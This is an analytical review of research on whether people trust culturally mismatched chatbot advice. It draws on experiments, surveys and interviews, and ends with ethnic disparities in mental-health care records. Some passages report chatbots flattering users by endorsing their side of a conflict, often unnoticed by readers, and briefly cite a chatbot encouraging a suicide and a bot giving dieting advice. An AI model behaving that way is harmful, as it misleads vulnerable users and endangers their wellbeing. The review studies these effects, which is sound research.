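People may be more alert to mistakes when a chatbot discusses their own country than when it chooses a word badly in an email. Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, had 316 Americans and 289 people from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk to a chatbot in their own language about subjects such as abortion and genetically modified crops. Two versions of the chatbot presented the arguments that different people in a country make, but only one matched the participant's culture. A third, the control, stuck to one opinion and gave no cultural background. Participants answered questions about their empathy with other cultures before and after the conversation, and labelled the chatbot's replies with tags such as "respectful" or "culturally unknowledgeable".

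The many-sided conversations were linked to greater empathy among Americans, but only indirectly. Americans who talked to the chatbot that did not match their culture showed more positive emotion, and people who felt more positive reported more empathy. Latin Americans showed no clear gain. Only the chatbot was assigned at random, so people already inclined to empathy may have enjoyed the conversation more. The difference between the two groups is also less certain than the headline result, because the estimated effect through emotion was 0.038 for Americans and 0.013 for Latin Americans, with margins of error wide enough that the two could be equal. The gap was larger for the effect through satisfaction with the chatbot.

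Latin Americans tagged the chatbot as disrespectful more often than Americans did, whichever version they used. Villanueva and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the model's knowledge of Latin America, but the comments they quote are less specific than that. A Brazilian complained that a reply read like an essay for the national school exam, and a Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes. An American could have made similar complaints about a shallow answer. Latin Americans might also have used the tag more because the chatbot's Spanish and Portuguese were stilted, or because they were more willing to use negative tags.

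Whatever the cause, these users found fault with fluent replies in their own languages, which counts against the strongest version of Barkin's argument about fluency. But they were discussing their own countries' politics, which they probably knew well, and the screen invited them to criticize by offering a row of tags to choose from. A woman asking a chatbot about her marriage would not be offered such tags. Villanueva and colleagues also did not measure whether people who called the chatbot disrespectful were less influenced by what it told them.

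### Humanlike design and trust

Critics often worry that people will trust a chatbot because they anthropomorphize it, meaning they attribute human qualities to it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 3,500 people. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o in their own languages for about four minutes, on everyday subjects such as food. About 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 78% found it empathetic.

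The researchers then asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% of people mentioned the flow of the conversation, and 24% mentioned how well the chatbot understood their point of view. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly. These explanations are therefore fairly close to perceived attunement, though nobody had asked about culture.

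The second experiment tested trust among 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave one version of a chatbot a human icon, a local first name, an informal style and pauses before replying. They instructed a second version to be warm, ask friendly questions and adapt to the user's manner. A third version had both sets of features, and a fourth had neither. People rated the version with both sets 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither, and they wrote more to it.

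Participants trusted the humanlike version no more than the other one. In a game with real stakes, each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The average amounts for the two versions were almost identical (Cohen's d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference as small as 0.2. The humanlike features, including a friendly name and emojis, also made no difference to how competent the chatbot seemed or how closely its values seemed to match the user's, the two qualities on which justified trust depends according to Manzini and colleagues.

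The averages may hide differences between countries. Humanlike design raised reported trust among Brazilian participants, while Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the human icon, name and informal style but not the warm manner. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so these results are worth testing again before being used in product design.

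A chat about food also gives people little reason to care whether the chatbot understands their culture, and entrusting it with points is very different from following its advice about a father-in-law. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues caution that humanlike design may affect trust differently when people want medical advice or help in a crisis. None of their chatbots claimed to know the user's customs, so the experiments distinguish seeming human from being trusted but do not test whether people trust a chatbot more when it seems to understand their culture.

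### Chatbots with the user's dialect or race

A chatbot that writes in a community's dialect more strongly suggests that it belongs to that community. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) studied 498 US speakers of African American English and 487 US speakers of queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered questions about details that are hard to remember, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves, and the researchers measured reliance as the share of suggestions they accepted.

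Basoah and colleagues found that speakers of African American English relied slightly more on an AI that wrote standard English than on one that used their dialect (d = 0.12), and also trusted the standard English version more (d = 0.19). The researchers had expected people to rely more on the AI that wrote like them. Some enjoyed the dialect version, but others felt mocked, and one wrote that it "sounds like a joke and not natural". Speakers of queer slang felt more as if they were with someone when the AI used their slang, but did not trust it or rely on it significantly more.

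This experiment comes closest to testing whether perceived attunement leads to reliance, because it varies a cultural cue and records what people do. It still falls well short, since its measure counts every accepted suggestion, good or bad, and remembering a watch takes no cultural knowledge. People may also reasonably think that slang has nothing to do with accuracy, but someone asking how to talk to her grandmother might take a familiar dialect as a sign that the adviser knows families like hers.

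The study also found that people's satisfaction with the AI correlated with their reliance on it at 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the group and the version. The two measures therefore shared 8% to 19% of their variation, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor substitute for observing what people accept.

Reactions to dialect also seem to depend on whether the chatbot writes or speaks. In *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025), university students who regularly use African American English judged chatbots in 100 prepared conversations. In text, they rated the standard English chatbot highest on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for its role. In speech, they rated an African American voice with standard English wording highest, above a standard voice reading the same words. The heaviest use of dialect got the lowest ratings in both text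 and speech, probably because the models relied on exaggerated phonetic spellings. Only 12 students rated the text and eight the speech, and they were judging other people's conversations.

*Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Liao and He with therapy chatbots. Participants felt closer to a chatbot of their own apparent race and were more satisfied with it, and African Americans had the strongest preference for a match. Some designers hope to reproduce the rapport that ethnic matching is supposed to bring between human therapists and clients. The result was more favourable than in the dialect study, possibly because a chatbot can share a person's apparent race without imitating how they talk, which offended people in that study. However, closeness and satisfaction do not show whether people took the chatbot's advice.

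The effect of a cultural cue also depends on the listener. Pinhanez and colleagues built a synthetic voice from recordings of an African American speaker. African American professionals recognized it as African American, but a general sample of Americans did not. A company that adds a cultural cue can't assume that every user will notice it, or that those who do will welcome it.

### Advice that agrees with the user

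People may also feel understood because a chatbot accepts their account of what happened. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined about 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They separated three things a supportive reply can do: soothe the user, offer another way of seeing the situation, or endorse the user's view of who or what is to blame. When they told the model to reply as a close friend, it soothed and endorsed more than by default, and offered other perspectives slightly less. When they told it to reply as a therapist, it also soothed more than by default, but it endorsed less and offered other perspectives more.

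In the final part of the study, 94 American adults rated a sample of replies with a checklist covering each of these behaviours. Two clinically trained annotators had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and the majority of lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). The raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful. They could therefore like a reply without noticing that it had taken the writer's side.

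For example, a newly married woman might write that her mother-in-law's silence at dinner shows contempt. In a high-context family, the silence may be a way to avoid a quarrel. A kind reply that accepts her interpretation could lead her into a confrontation that nobody else wanted. The reply could do this without getting any obscure cultural fact wrong, and she may find it perceptive precisely because it agrees with her.

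This application to culture goes beyond what Chi and colleagues tested. Their raters were all in the United States and read replies to other people's posts. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two trained annotators also agreed only weakly about endorsement (0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the standard used to judge the lay raters was itself uncertain. A woman reading a reply to her own post might be less likely to notice the endorsement because she already believes her version, though this is a guess.

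People look for more than agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. For example, someone who cares more about friendship than achievement might have to choose between going to a friend's party and preparing for a presentation. The first adviser recommends the party because going shows care for the friend. The second also recommends it, but because going is good for the person's reputation. The third recommends staying at home because a lasting friendship doesn't require overstretching oneself.

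Participants most often wanted to ask the third kind of adviser, which used the participants' own values to argue for the option those values seemed to oppose. It received 40% of their choices, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative when it comes with reasons they care about. But the researchers inferred the expected decision from a questionnaire and never asked participants what they would do, so some may simply have wanted to stay at home.

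If the finding holds for culture, advice could be most appealing when it uses a family's own language of duty to recommend something the family would reject. That might help a daughter see a way out, or it might hide a serious mismatch. Participants were more cautious about letting an adviser act for them. When they considered new tasks, they turned down all three advisers in 38% of these choices, compared with 12% of choices about whom to consult, and they no longer preferred the third adviser. Wanting to hear from an adviser is therefore weak evidence that someone would do what it recommends.

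### The untested link

A limited search found no experiment that varies how well an AI system seems to know the user's culture, gives some users bad advice, and measures how much they rely on it. The central claim in the argument for harm, that people are more likely to act on unsuitable advice when the system seems to understand their culture, therefore appears to be untested.

Researchers could use existing methods for most of an experiment on how people use culturally mismatched AI output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several studies in which people received wrong AI output about nutrition, mazes or law-school admission questions. The researchers varied explanations, sources or disclaimers and recorded whether people followed the wrong output. A new experiment could vary a cultural cue in the same way.

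For example, Indonesian office workers might ask an AI adviser how to turn down a request from an older colleague. Half would see an opening message describing the adviser as trained on Indonesian workplace customs, and the other half would use the same adviser without that message. Within each half, some would get a sound draft and others a draft that Indonesian readers had already judged rude. Everyone would then edit the draft and send it to a real person.

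Suppose that, without the message, 60% of people send the sound draft largely unchanged and 30% send the rude one. If the message raises these figures to 80% and 50%, people rely more on the adviser whether it is right or wrong, and the harm depends on how often it is wrong. If only the figure for the rude draft rises, the message makes people worse at catching rudeness without making them more likely to use good advice. Researchers could repeat the experiment with foreigners who have just started work in Jakarta, to see whether the message misleads newcomers more.

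## What users report in surveys, interviews and chat records

Researchers need surveys to find out how many people take their own troubles to a chatbot, because experiments last only a few minutes and often assign the task. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025. Of these, 28.9% said they had used a chatbot for emotional support, such as managing stress, processing emotions or personal reflection. Among those users, 49% had wanted help with stress and anxiety, 30% help with a relationship, and 18% company. Users could give several purposes, and 45% included curiosity, so some of this use was probably not very serious.

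The next table shows how use varied by country. It also gives users' average score, from 1 to 5, on a measure that combined trust with confidence in the chatbot's privacy.

| Country | Had used a chatbot for emotional support | Users' trust and privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 59.0% | 4.30 |
| Spain | 49.0% | 3.60 |
| United States | 31.5% | 4.14 |
| Italy | 29.2% | 3.63 |
| Germany | 24.6% | 3.65 |
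| Netherlands | 20.8% | 3.49 |
| France | 20.2% | 3.67 |

The British figure probably overstates use in Britain. In the British sample, 45% of people were aged 25 to 34, compared with 12% in the French one, and use was very common at that age. About a quarter of the British users also said they had a doctorate. Reweighting the British sample to match the ages in the French one lowers the British figure to about 38%, closing more than half of the gap between the two countries. The survey is therefore better evidence that a substantial minority use chatbots this way than it is of how the countries compare.

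Users who placed themselves at the top of a ten-rung social ladder trusted chatbots most, averaging 4.32, compared with 3.60 for those on the fifth rung. Religious and married users also trusted chatbots more than other users did. The pattern by age was less clear. Users aged 18 to 24 averaged 3.55, about the same as those over 65, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to make people trusting. The survey had only two users under 18, too few to tell whether this holds for teenagers.

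British and American users remained more trusting after Amat-Lefort and colleagues controlled for age, status, religion and other personal characteristics. The researchers suggest this may be because English speakers get a better product. Only users answered the questions about trust, so the scores leave out people who distrusted chatbots too much to try one.

All seven countries are Western, which is a serious limitation. Advice based on Western norms should suit more people there than in Indonesia or Nigeria, so findings about Dutch users' trust can't be assumed to apply to Nigerians. The sample included 83 Muslim users, some of whom may have families with different expectations about marriage or duty. Their trust averaged 3.94, slightly above that of Christians (3.87) and well above that of people with no religion (3.54). If they had often received unsuitable advice and blamed the chatbot,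 their score would probably be lower. But the group is small, and nobody asked them what their families expected.

### Perceived bias and trust

Users also rated how much they agreed that the chatbot "understands my cultural context when responding to my concerns", which is very close to perceived attunement. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) combines this question with four others into a measure of perceived bias. Two of the four were about whether the chatbot respected the user's views and avoided biased assumptions about their religion or culture, and the other two were about assumptions about gender and sexual orientation. This second paper analyses the same 1,343 users as the first, so it does not provide independent support.

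Every statement in the measure praises the chatbot, so users who don't agree with the statements are counted as perceiving bias. A user who thinks a chatbot is fair but ignorant of her culture would score higher on "bias" than one who thinks it understands her. The measure therefore partly captures whether users think the chatbot fails to understand them, although only two of its five statements mention culture.

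Users who perceived more bias trusted the chatbot less, but the difference was small after allowing for how private, personalized and humanlike they found it. Among users who rated those three qualities equally, a one standard deviation increase in perceived bias was associated with about a tenth of a standard deviation less trust (a coefficient of −0.11). Before those allowances, the relationship was much stronger, with an estimated correlation of about 0.72 in magnitude. Users who liked one thing about the chatbot tended to like everything else about it, which makes it hard to isolate the role of culture.

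The order of events is also unclear because users answered all the questions in one sitting. They may trust a chatbot because it seems to understand their culture, or they may like it for other reasons and then agree when asked whether it understands them.

The link between bias and trust was statistically clear only in Italy and Spain, where the coefficient was −0.33, compared with close to zero in the other countries. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that Southern Europeans are more sensitive to signs of prejudice, but they compared ten relationships across five ways of dividing the sample, so the regional difference needs another test.

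The survey's other finding complicates the argument for harm. Among users over 45, and among those without a college degree, belief in the chatbot's practical benefits significantly predicted how often people used it, but trust did not. A woman who doubts that a chatbot understands her family may still consult it at two in the morning because nobody else is awake. Warning her that it has Western assumptions might reduce her trust without changing how often she uses it. The survey did not measure how far users followed the chatbot's advice.

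### Users who noticed a mismatch

Interviews give a better idea of what people notice. For *The Typing Cure*, Song, Pendse and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people who had used chatbots for mental health support. They recruited at least one person from every inhabited continent, mostly through social media and online forums, and spoke to each for about an hour. Several participants found that the advice assumed an American or European life. Jiho, a 23-year-old South Korean (all names are pseudonyms), said that "chatting with ChatGPT is like chatting with a person in California". He found it helpful but poor at reflecting Korean culture.

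Umar, who lives in Nigeria, objected that ChatGPT suggested therapists, which people around him don't really have. If you ask Nigerians for support, he said, "the first answer they will give you is to pray". Aditi, in India, found that ChatGPT's advice about her family assumed Western relationships and would not have worked. Farah, an Iranian and white woman in Switzerland, received suggestions for a Western type of meditation, but the only kind of meditation she knew was prayer.

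Clumsy language reminds people that an AI adviser comes from somewhere else. Mina, another South Korean, said that ChatGPT's Korean looked translated, and Jiho wrote to it in English because it handled Korean honorifics badly. Current users may lack this clue, and as models become more fluent, people may have to judge the advice by its content alone, as Barkin's Indonesian friend did.

Participants in a more recent study complained about a chatbot's advice even though they spoke fluent English. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop in the summer of 2026 with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic adults aged 18 to 24 on the American West Coast. Participants had two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT and wrote a short review after each. An Asian international student who had asked about academic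 stress and language barriers wrote that the chatbot "didn't ask about my background, so the advice was somewhat general".

Another international student told the chatbot about burnout and the pressure to repay her parents' sacrifices by succeeding. It recommended self-care. She thought this treated her exhaustion as an individual problem, when for her it was tied to what she owed her family and to how hard it was to discuss mental health at home. She called the chatbot excellent at providing comfort and suggesting next steps, but felt that it missed more complicated cultural experiences.

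To test ChatGPT, two Hispanic participants wrote as a high school student whose white friend supported anti-immigration policies. ChatGPT advised that it was okay to stay quiet in political discussions. The participants thought this ignored the obligation some people feel to stand up for their community, though it may be sensible advice for someone who only wants to keep the peace. One also rejected the advice that politics should not normally end a friendship, because she thought a friend's politics could reveal their character.

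The evidence from Indian adolescents is more mixed. Sehgal, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 362 people aged 12 to 23 in English and interviewed 14 of them. Of the survey respondents, 27% had talked to a chatbot about personal issues, and 79% of those who had found it helpful. The interviewees searched the web for help with an imagined problem, then tried a chatbot that the researchers had built to give short, supportive replies and ask one question at a time.

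The interviewees' clearest complaints about foreign advice seem to be about web searches. One had found a helpline for California and asked, "how is that helpful to me?" Their complaints about chatbots were less specific. One said that ChatGPT gave general bullet points that didn't feel tailored to her situation, but an American teenager might have the same complaint. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that existing chatbots lack cultural relevance, but their interviews are better evidence that young Indians find chatbots impersonal. Only four of the 14 had discussed personal or mental health matters with a chatbot before the study.

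A chatbot's foreign outlook can also attract users. Mina is bisexual, and her parents sometimes made discriminatory remarks about LGBTQ people. She turned to ChatGPT partly because she expected its American background to make it more inclusive. One of the Indian interviewees said she would rather use a chatbot when she felt judged by friends or family. A survey that counted every user who found a chatbot "Western" as dissatisfied would misclassify both women.

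### How users supply the missing context

Users can prevent some mismatches by explaining their circumstances, but researchers have published less about what users type than about how they feel afterwards. In the seven-country survey, 54% of users shared what they said was their latest request for emotional support. Of the resulting 731 prompts, 267 concerned well-being or relationships, 213 were unusable (including filler and refusals), and the rest concerned matters such as physical health or work.

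The well-being prompts covered similar topics across countries, including stress, loneliness, family and conflict with partners, but people may have needed different advice. A Spanish user and a Dutch user may both ask about caring for an ageing father while having quite different ideas about whose job it is. We can't tell from the prompts whether people needed different advice, because Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked them to remove names and personal details and did not collect the chatbot's replies. Removing those details protected people's privacy, but it may also have removed the facts needed to judge whether an answer fitted.

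The workshop provides more detail because participants donated their conversations. The student with burnout began hers with a paragraph giving her age, gender and country of origin. ChatGPT's answer used these details but described her as an immigrant building a life in a new country, and added that many adult children of immigrants struggle with the same question. She was an international student, so the details she gave had led to an answer about the wrong group instead of a general one.

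Correcting such assumptions takes work. Some participants said that chatbots forgot details they had shared moments earlier, and one was tired of explaining things repeatedly. The group proposed a questionnaire about ethnicity, immigration history, household relationships and values, whose answers would inform every later conversation. Jeon and colleagues worry about privacy, since participants rarely considered what a company could infer from all these details together. ChatGPT may have seemed more forgetful than usual in the workshop because participants used its temporary mode, so it could not draw on earlier conversations in which they might have described their families.

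Users need some experience to know what to explain to a chatbot. One Indian interviewee said she gave the chatbot context because she was familiar with ChatGPT, and thought many people would not know to do this. She wanted the chatbot to ask first. Most interviewees liked how the researchers' chatbot asked questions, and felt this made it more personal than ChatGPT. One disliked it because she wanted comfort, and found that questions she had never considered added to her stress.

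Users like chatbots to ask them questions, which makes misplaced trust harder to study. A chatbot that asks about a woman's brothers may seem to understand her family even if it then gives her the same advice as before. The Indian interviews measured whether questions made the chatbot feel more personal, but not whether its answers improved.

Even a full account of someone's background may not lead to a single set of norms. Firuza, a Central Asian woman living in South Korea, told Song and colleagues that she needed two psychologists, one who understood how people in her home country thought about distress and another who understood her life in Korea. A chatbot given only her nationality would lack the context of her life in Korea.

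### How much noticing proves

Some interviewees saw that a chatbot's advice did not fit their culture, even though its replies were fluent and friendly. They explained the mismatch precisely and judged the advice accordingly. One workshop participant had never used ChatGPT for mental health support because he expected "one-size-fits-all" advice. However, none of the studies describes anyone who stopped using a chatbot because of a cultural mismatch. The one interviewee who gave up registering for a chatbot did so because it asked for her phone number.

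It is much harder to tell how many mismatches people miss. A user may see one answer as foreign and accept the next as neutral. Jiho compared ChatGPT to a Californian, but he also described its answers as neutral and unbiased, a kind of average of what people would say. Aditi noticed that its advice didn't suit an Indian family, yet she valued its "unbiased perspective" on the mental health of people in crime stories. Both knew the chatbot could be culturally wrong, but neither concluded that its answers always reflect a particular cultural perspective.

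There is also a difference between noticing a mismatch once and noticing most of them. If someone has the same chance of catching each mismatched answer, then:

chance of noticing at least one = 1 − (1 − chance of catching each one)^number of mismatched answers

Most people in an interview study can remember a mismatched answer even if they missed nearly all the ones they received. As a hypothetical example, suppose a woman notices only 5% of the mismatched answers she gets. After 30 such answers, she has a 79% chance of having noticed at least one. She could then give an interviewer a vivid example, although she would typically have missed 28 or 29 others.

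Interview methods further inflate how often users seem to notice mismatches. People who volunteer to discuss chatbots have often thought about them more than other users have. Song and colleagues recruited partly from forums for chatbot enthusiasts and asked when ChatGPT had surprised people, a question that can't capture mismatches nobody noticed. In the workshop, the researchers asked participants to imagine what another young person of color would want to know, then had them review the answers. Someone who asks for help after an argument with her mother has no reason to read the reply so critically.

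A larger survey would not solve this problem, because users can give the same answer whether the advice they got was good or bad. Two men might both agree that a chatbot understands their cultural context, even though one got advice that suited his family and the other doesn't yet know that the advice he got will offend his father. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to see the chatbot's replies, have people from a similar background judge them, and compare those judgements with the users' own. Even those judges could miss something, as lay raters did when chatbots endorsed a writer's side of a story.

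### From a bad answer to an injury

None of the users in these studies said that a culturally mismatched answer had led to concrete harm, such as a broken engagement, a lost job or an abandoned treatment. Most of the users who reported mismatches had recognized the advice as unsuitable, so they were the least likely to have followed it.

Song and colleagues also cite two cases of serious harm linked to chatbots that they do not attribute to a clash of cultural norms. In one, a man took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to. In the other, an American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot after the bot gave users dieting advice, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder in any country.

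Harm from a cultural mismatch would be harder to document than a death, after which relatives or lawyers may search the person's conversations. Nobody is likely to do so after a family rift, and a man whose uncle no longer speaks to him may blame his uncle or himself before he blames an assumption in a chatbot's reply. To establish that the advice caused the rift, a researcher would need the original conversation, evidence that the man followed the advice, and some reason to think that different advice would have turned out better. Song and colleagues recommend recruiting people who have had harmful experiences with chatbots, which would find such cases more directly than asking a general sample.

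The evidence that people act on chatbots' advice is better. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomized trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a model's personal advice after a single 20-minute conversation, even on high-stakes decisions. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had not measurably improved their well-being. The 79% is the top of a range and covers personal advice in general, so people may be less likely to follow advice to confront a parent or leave a marriage. But the invented example in the argument for harm assumed that only 10% of users who missed a mismatch would act on the advice. If 79% did, and the other figures stayed the same, the number harmed would rise from six in 1,000 to about 47.

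## Ethnic disparities in the records of mental health services

Researchers who study chatbots rarely find out whether a user got better, gave up on treatment or was admitted to hospital. Mental health services have recorded such outcomes for decades, usually along with the patient's ethnicity. Staff and patients often come from different backgrounds, so if cultural mismatch does serious harm, some of it should appear in these records.

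A record gives the patient's ethnicity but rarely shows whether the clinician understood her. Two women of Pakistani descent fall into the same category even if one moved from Lahore last year and the other has always lived in London. A gap between ethnic groups may come from misunderstanding, but also from poverty, language barriers, discrimination or differences in illness.

### Recovery in London's talking therapies

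NHS Talking Therapies is a national programme in England that treats anxiety and depression. *Differences in psychological treatment outcomes by ethnicity and gender* (Arundell, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) analysed the records of 98,063 adults referred to eight of its London services between 2008 and 2020. All had stated their ethnicity, had symptoms above a clinical cut-off at the start, and were no longer in treatment.

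Patients in these services regularly fill in questionnaires about their symptoms. A patient makes a "reliable recovery" if they start above the cut-off for depression or anxiety, finish below it for both, and improve by more than the questionnaire's margin of error. A woman whose depression score falls from 11 to 8 has crossed the cut-off of 10, but she counts as reliably recovered only if her score drops by at least six points or her anxiety clearly improves.

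By this measure, 49% of White British patients recovered, compared with 42% of all other patients. The other patients had more severe symptoms at the start, were less likely to have a job (70% against 78%) and more often lived in deprived areas. Arundell and colleagues therefore adjusted for the service, age, gender, long-term physical illness, diagnosis, severity of symptoms, neighbourhood deprivation, employment and psychiatric medication. The table gives odds ratios relative to White British patients.

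| Ethnic group | Recovery, unadjusted | Recovery, adjusted | Deterioration, adjusted | Drop-out, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| Black | 0.80 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Chinese | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Other | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| White, not British | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 0.92 |

For Asian patients, an odds ratio of 0.82 means that roughly 44 in 100 would recover, compared with 49 in 100 similar White British patients. About 10 in 100 would get clearly worse, compared with 7. The gap in recovery between Black and White British patients disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors, mainly severity and diagnosis, but Black patients were still more likely to drop out.

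The adjusted figures may leave out some of the harm. If Black patients start therapy more unwell because they distrusted the service, or because a family doctor missed their depression, adjusting for severity removes those effects from the comparison. Arundell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which factors to adjust for.

Misunderstanding between therapist and patient could explain the remaining gap for Asian patients, but the analysis did not include the therapist's background or the patient's first language. White patients who were not British also did slightly worse than White British patients. Many come from elsewhere in Europe, and Arundell and colleagues speculate that recent migration or limited English may have made therapy less effective for them. The same could be true of some Asian patients. Waiting times are a less likely explanation, because minority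 patients as a whole waited only about five days longer to start treatment.

Among both men and women, Asian patients, patients in the "Other" group and non-British White patients were more likely to deteriorate. Drop-out differed more by gender. Black men had 42% higher odds of dropping out than White British men, while Black women had 8% higher odds than White British women. Chinese women recovered more often than White British women (1.25), but the estimate for Chinese men (1.06) was too imprecise to show whether they differed from Chinese women.

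Arundell and colleagues suggest offering more sessions, because more sessions were associated with slightly better recovery for Black and Mixed-ethnicity patients and less drop-out for Asian patients. But dropping out itself reduces the number of sessions a patient has, so the records can't show that extra sessions would have kept patients in treatment.

### Schizophrenia diagnoses in the United States

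Psychiatrists have to write down their diagnoses, whereas therapists can misunderstand a patient without leaving any trace in the records. In *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018) combined 55 American studies and found that the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for White people. The gap had been stable for three decades. If psychiatrists at a hospital diagnosed 20% of their White patients with schizophrenia, this odds ratio would mean that they diagnosed about 38% of their Black patients with it.

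Structured interviews, in which clinicians ask every patient the same questions, should reduce the disparity if psychiatrists are jumping to conclusions. The odds ratio was 1.77 in studies that used structured interviews and 2.43 in those that did not, but this difference could be due to chance. Olbert and colleagues conclude that structured interviews may reduce the disparity a little but do not eliminate it. Clinicians still have to interpret the answers. For example, a patient who says that the police are watching him may be deluded, or he may live on a street where they stop him every week.

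Van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024), in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, reached a similar figure of 2.07 and looked for evidence that did not depend on a psychiatrist's judgement. They combined studies of psychotic symptoms and milder experiences, such as hearing voices. Many of these studies were surveys of students or the general public. Black participants scored slightly higher than White participants, by 0.10 standard deviations. Biased diagnosis can't explain a difference in what people report about themselves, so van der Ven and colleagues argue that it does not fully explain the disparity.

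But a difference of 0.10 is much too small to explain a doubling of diagnoses. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, only about 1.3% of Black people would score above a threshold that 1% of White people exceed. Latino participants scored even higher (0.15) but were not clearly more likely than White people to have a schizophrenia diagnosis.

Some of the disparity may arise because psychiatrists overlook mood symptoms in Black patients. Bazargan-Hejazi, Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits*, studied 1,155 visits to American doctors' offices for schizophrenia and related disorders. Compared with White patients, Black patients had 1.94 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis but 0.42 times the odds of a diagnosis of schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with major mood symptoms.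 The study included only people diagnosed with one of these disorders, so its figures don't measure how common psychosis is in either group.

The same data contain some evidence against this explanation. Doctors recorded depression in 25% of Black patients' schizophrenia visits and 19% of White patients', a difference that could be due to chance. If doctors were overlooking low mood in Black patients, one might expect the rate for Black patients to be lower.

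A more direct test is to hide the patient's race. The University of Texas at Austin's *Balancing the art and science of psychiatric diagnosis* describes a 2012 study at six American medical centres in which experts rated patients' mood symptoms without knowing their race. The ratings did not differ significantly between Black and White patients, but clinicians who knew the patients' race had diagnosed schizophrenia more often in the Black patients. This is good evidence that clinicians gave Black patients' mood symptoms too little weight, although the two groups could have differed in their psychotic symptoms.

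### Negative language in emergency notes

Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, looked for bias in what psychiatrists wrote. They collected the first emergency psychiatric note for each of 29,005 patients at a large American medical centre. A language model read each sentence as if it were the patient and labelled it negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then calculated:

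negative sentence ratio = negative sentences / all sentences

The ratio averaged 0.28 for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 0.22 for patients with anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder or trauma-related conditions. It predicted a schizophrenia diagnosis more strongly for Black patients than for White patients. Being Black no longer significantly predicted the diagnosis once the researchers included the ratio in their model, which they interpret as suggesting that exposure to clinician bias explains some of the racial gap.

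Their model does not show this, because it allows the effect of the ratio to differ by race. In such a model, the figure for race normally describes patients whose notes contain no negative sentences, so it is weak evidence about whether negative language explains the gap for other patients. The ratio averaged 0.24 for Black patients, almost the same as for the whole sample, and a difference that small can't explain much of the gap.

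The study's odds ratios also seem to be wrong. It reports an odds ratio of 1.10 for Black patients before the ratio is included, but its patient counts show that 36% of Black patients and 21% of White patients received the diagnosis, an unadjusted odds ratio of 2.13. The paper describes a logistic regression, but its test statistics are those of a linear one. If the researchers did use a linear regression, their 1.10 represents a gap of roughly ten percentage points, far larger than an odds ratio of 1.10 would imply.

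A negative sentence may also accurately describe a very ill patient. "He was shouting at people who were not there" is unpleasant to read about oneself but may be true. Valentine and colleagues reply that the model refused to label the most explicit sentences, which would have excluded many of the most severe symptoms. This probably made little difference, because fewer than 1% of sentences initially lacked a label for any reason. To separate bias from severity, researchers could ask psychiatrists to write notes on recorded interviews with actors who use the same script but differ in race.

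### Access to treatment and compulsory detention

In Britain, Black people are less likely than White people to receive mental health treatment but much more likely to be detained for it. *Consensus on Culturally Competent Mental Health Services Recommendations* (Stepanova, Croke and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 6% of Black adults receive treatment, compared with 13% of White British adults. Common mental health problems affect 23% of the Black group and 17% of the White British group, so the gap is even wider relative to need. The paper does not give the year of these figures, and the current gap may be different.

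The Mental Health Act allows the authorities in England to hold people with a mental disorder in hospital for their own health or safety, or to protect others. The table shows more recent, official figures for these detentions per 100,000 people.

| Year | Black | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 306.8 | 72.9 | 4.2 |
| 2022–23 | 228 | 64 | 3.6 |
| 2023–24 | 242.3 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
| 2024–25 | 262.4 | 65.8 | 4.0 |

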